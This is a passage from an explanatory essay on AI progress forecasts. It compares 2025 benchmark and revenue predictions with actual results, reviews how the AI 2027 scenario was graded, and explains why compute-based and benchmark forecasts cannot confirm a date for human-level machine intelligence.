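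Some of the recent growth can't continue for long. According to Epoch AI, training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers will reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues. If training time then stopped growing, overall growth would fall from 10.7-fold to about 7.6-fold a year, unless developers used more chips instead. This change alone would add only a year and a half to the time needed for ten factors of ten, but slower growth in spending would add more.

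### Forecasts made for 2025

More recent forecasts have done better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict a set of results for the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents, most of whom had some experience in AI, but seldom more than five years. They expected very fast progress, and half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030.

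| Quantity | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
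| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Progress was faster than expected on Cybench and OSWorld but slower on SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose 9 points instead of the predicted 16. Some respondents had reasoned that companies were training their systems specifically for that test. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling and doubted that faulty questions explained it, because separate analyses put the benchmark's error rate at only 5–10%.

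The respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, but they predicted only about half the actual revenue. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

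The group underestimated sales but overestimated the growth of public concern about technology, expecting it to grow about fivefold when it grew by roughly half. No single correction for optimism would have fixed both forecasts.

Cotra came third in the survey. Her 2020 growth rates had been far too low, but a forecaster can judge the coming year well without knowing the right growth rate for decades. Kokotajlo came 41st of the 413 people on the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

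Progress in 2025 was also slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates that it was about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, which no system had reached even by the end of that year. At that rate, a milestone predicted to take two years would take just over three. The group calculated that if progress continued at this rate, the scenario's rapid takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

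The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and a single percentage can't describe every prediction equally well. But the group has acknowledged particular errors. In a reply to a reader, it accepted that its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 had been too high, because METR had not yet published its study of the question.

The tournament's participants predicted much slower AI progress than occurred, AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, and the survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks. The groups differ in who took part and how far ahead they looked, so these results don't show that forecasters have learned. Benchmark scores are easier to predict one year ahead than three. The LEAP panel, whose members were chosen to cover a wider range of opinion, will provide a better test when its scenarios for 2030 can be scored.

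### Why accurate inputs do not confirm a date

The AI Futures Project remarks that, taken naively, the survey's accurate benchmark forecasts suggest HLMI is on track for 2030. The caveat is warranted because respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The results therefore give no reason to prefer either group's date.

People can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree largely about whether benchmarks measure the abilities that HLMI requires. A year of benchmark results can't settle that, because both could have predicted the same scores.

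Tests of real work are more informative than a capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six AI models attempted tasks taken from the organisation's own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. So an accurate forecast of the index would not have been enough to predict when AI could do those jobs.

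The same problem affects compute-based forecasts. Measurements can confirm that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, but the forecast date also depends on how much of it transformative AI needs. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model, as updated by Crox, gives 2030, which matches current opinion. That agreement doesn't test the model, because nobody knows whether current opinion is right, and the same rapid progress has influenced both.

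Crox's changes to the growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from cutting the compute required by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He made this cut because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The growth rates came from data, but he found the 2.5% estimate hard to support with evidence.

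Disagreements about the compute requirement matter less while effective compute is growing fast. If two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 10,000, their dates are about seven years apart when effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but only about four years apart when it grows 10.7-fold a year. If growth slows before either requirement is met, the gap widens again.

Fast growth brings forward the tests of Cotra's other anchors, as well as the lifetime anchor. If effective compute grew by a constant factor of 10.7 a year from 2020, it would pass the medians of her short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors around 2028, 2031 and 2035, and reach the evolution anchor before 2040. Forecasters can't use the growth rates to work out in advance which of these anchors will turn out to be right.
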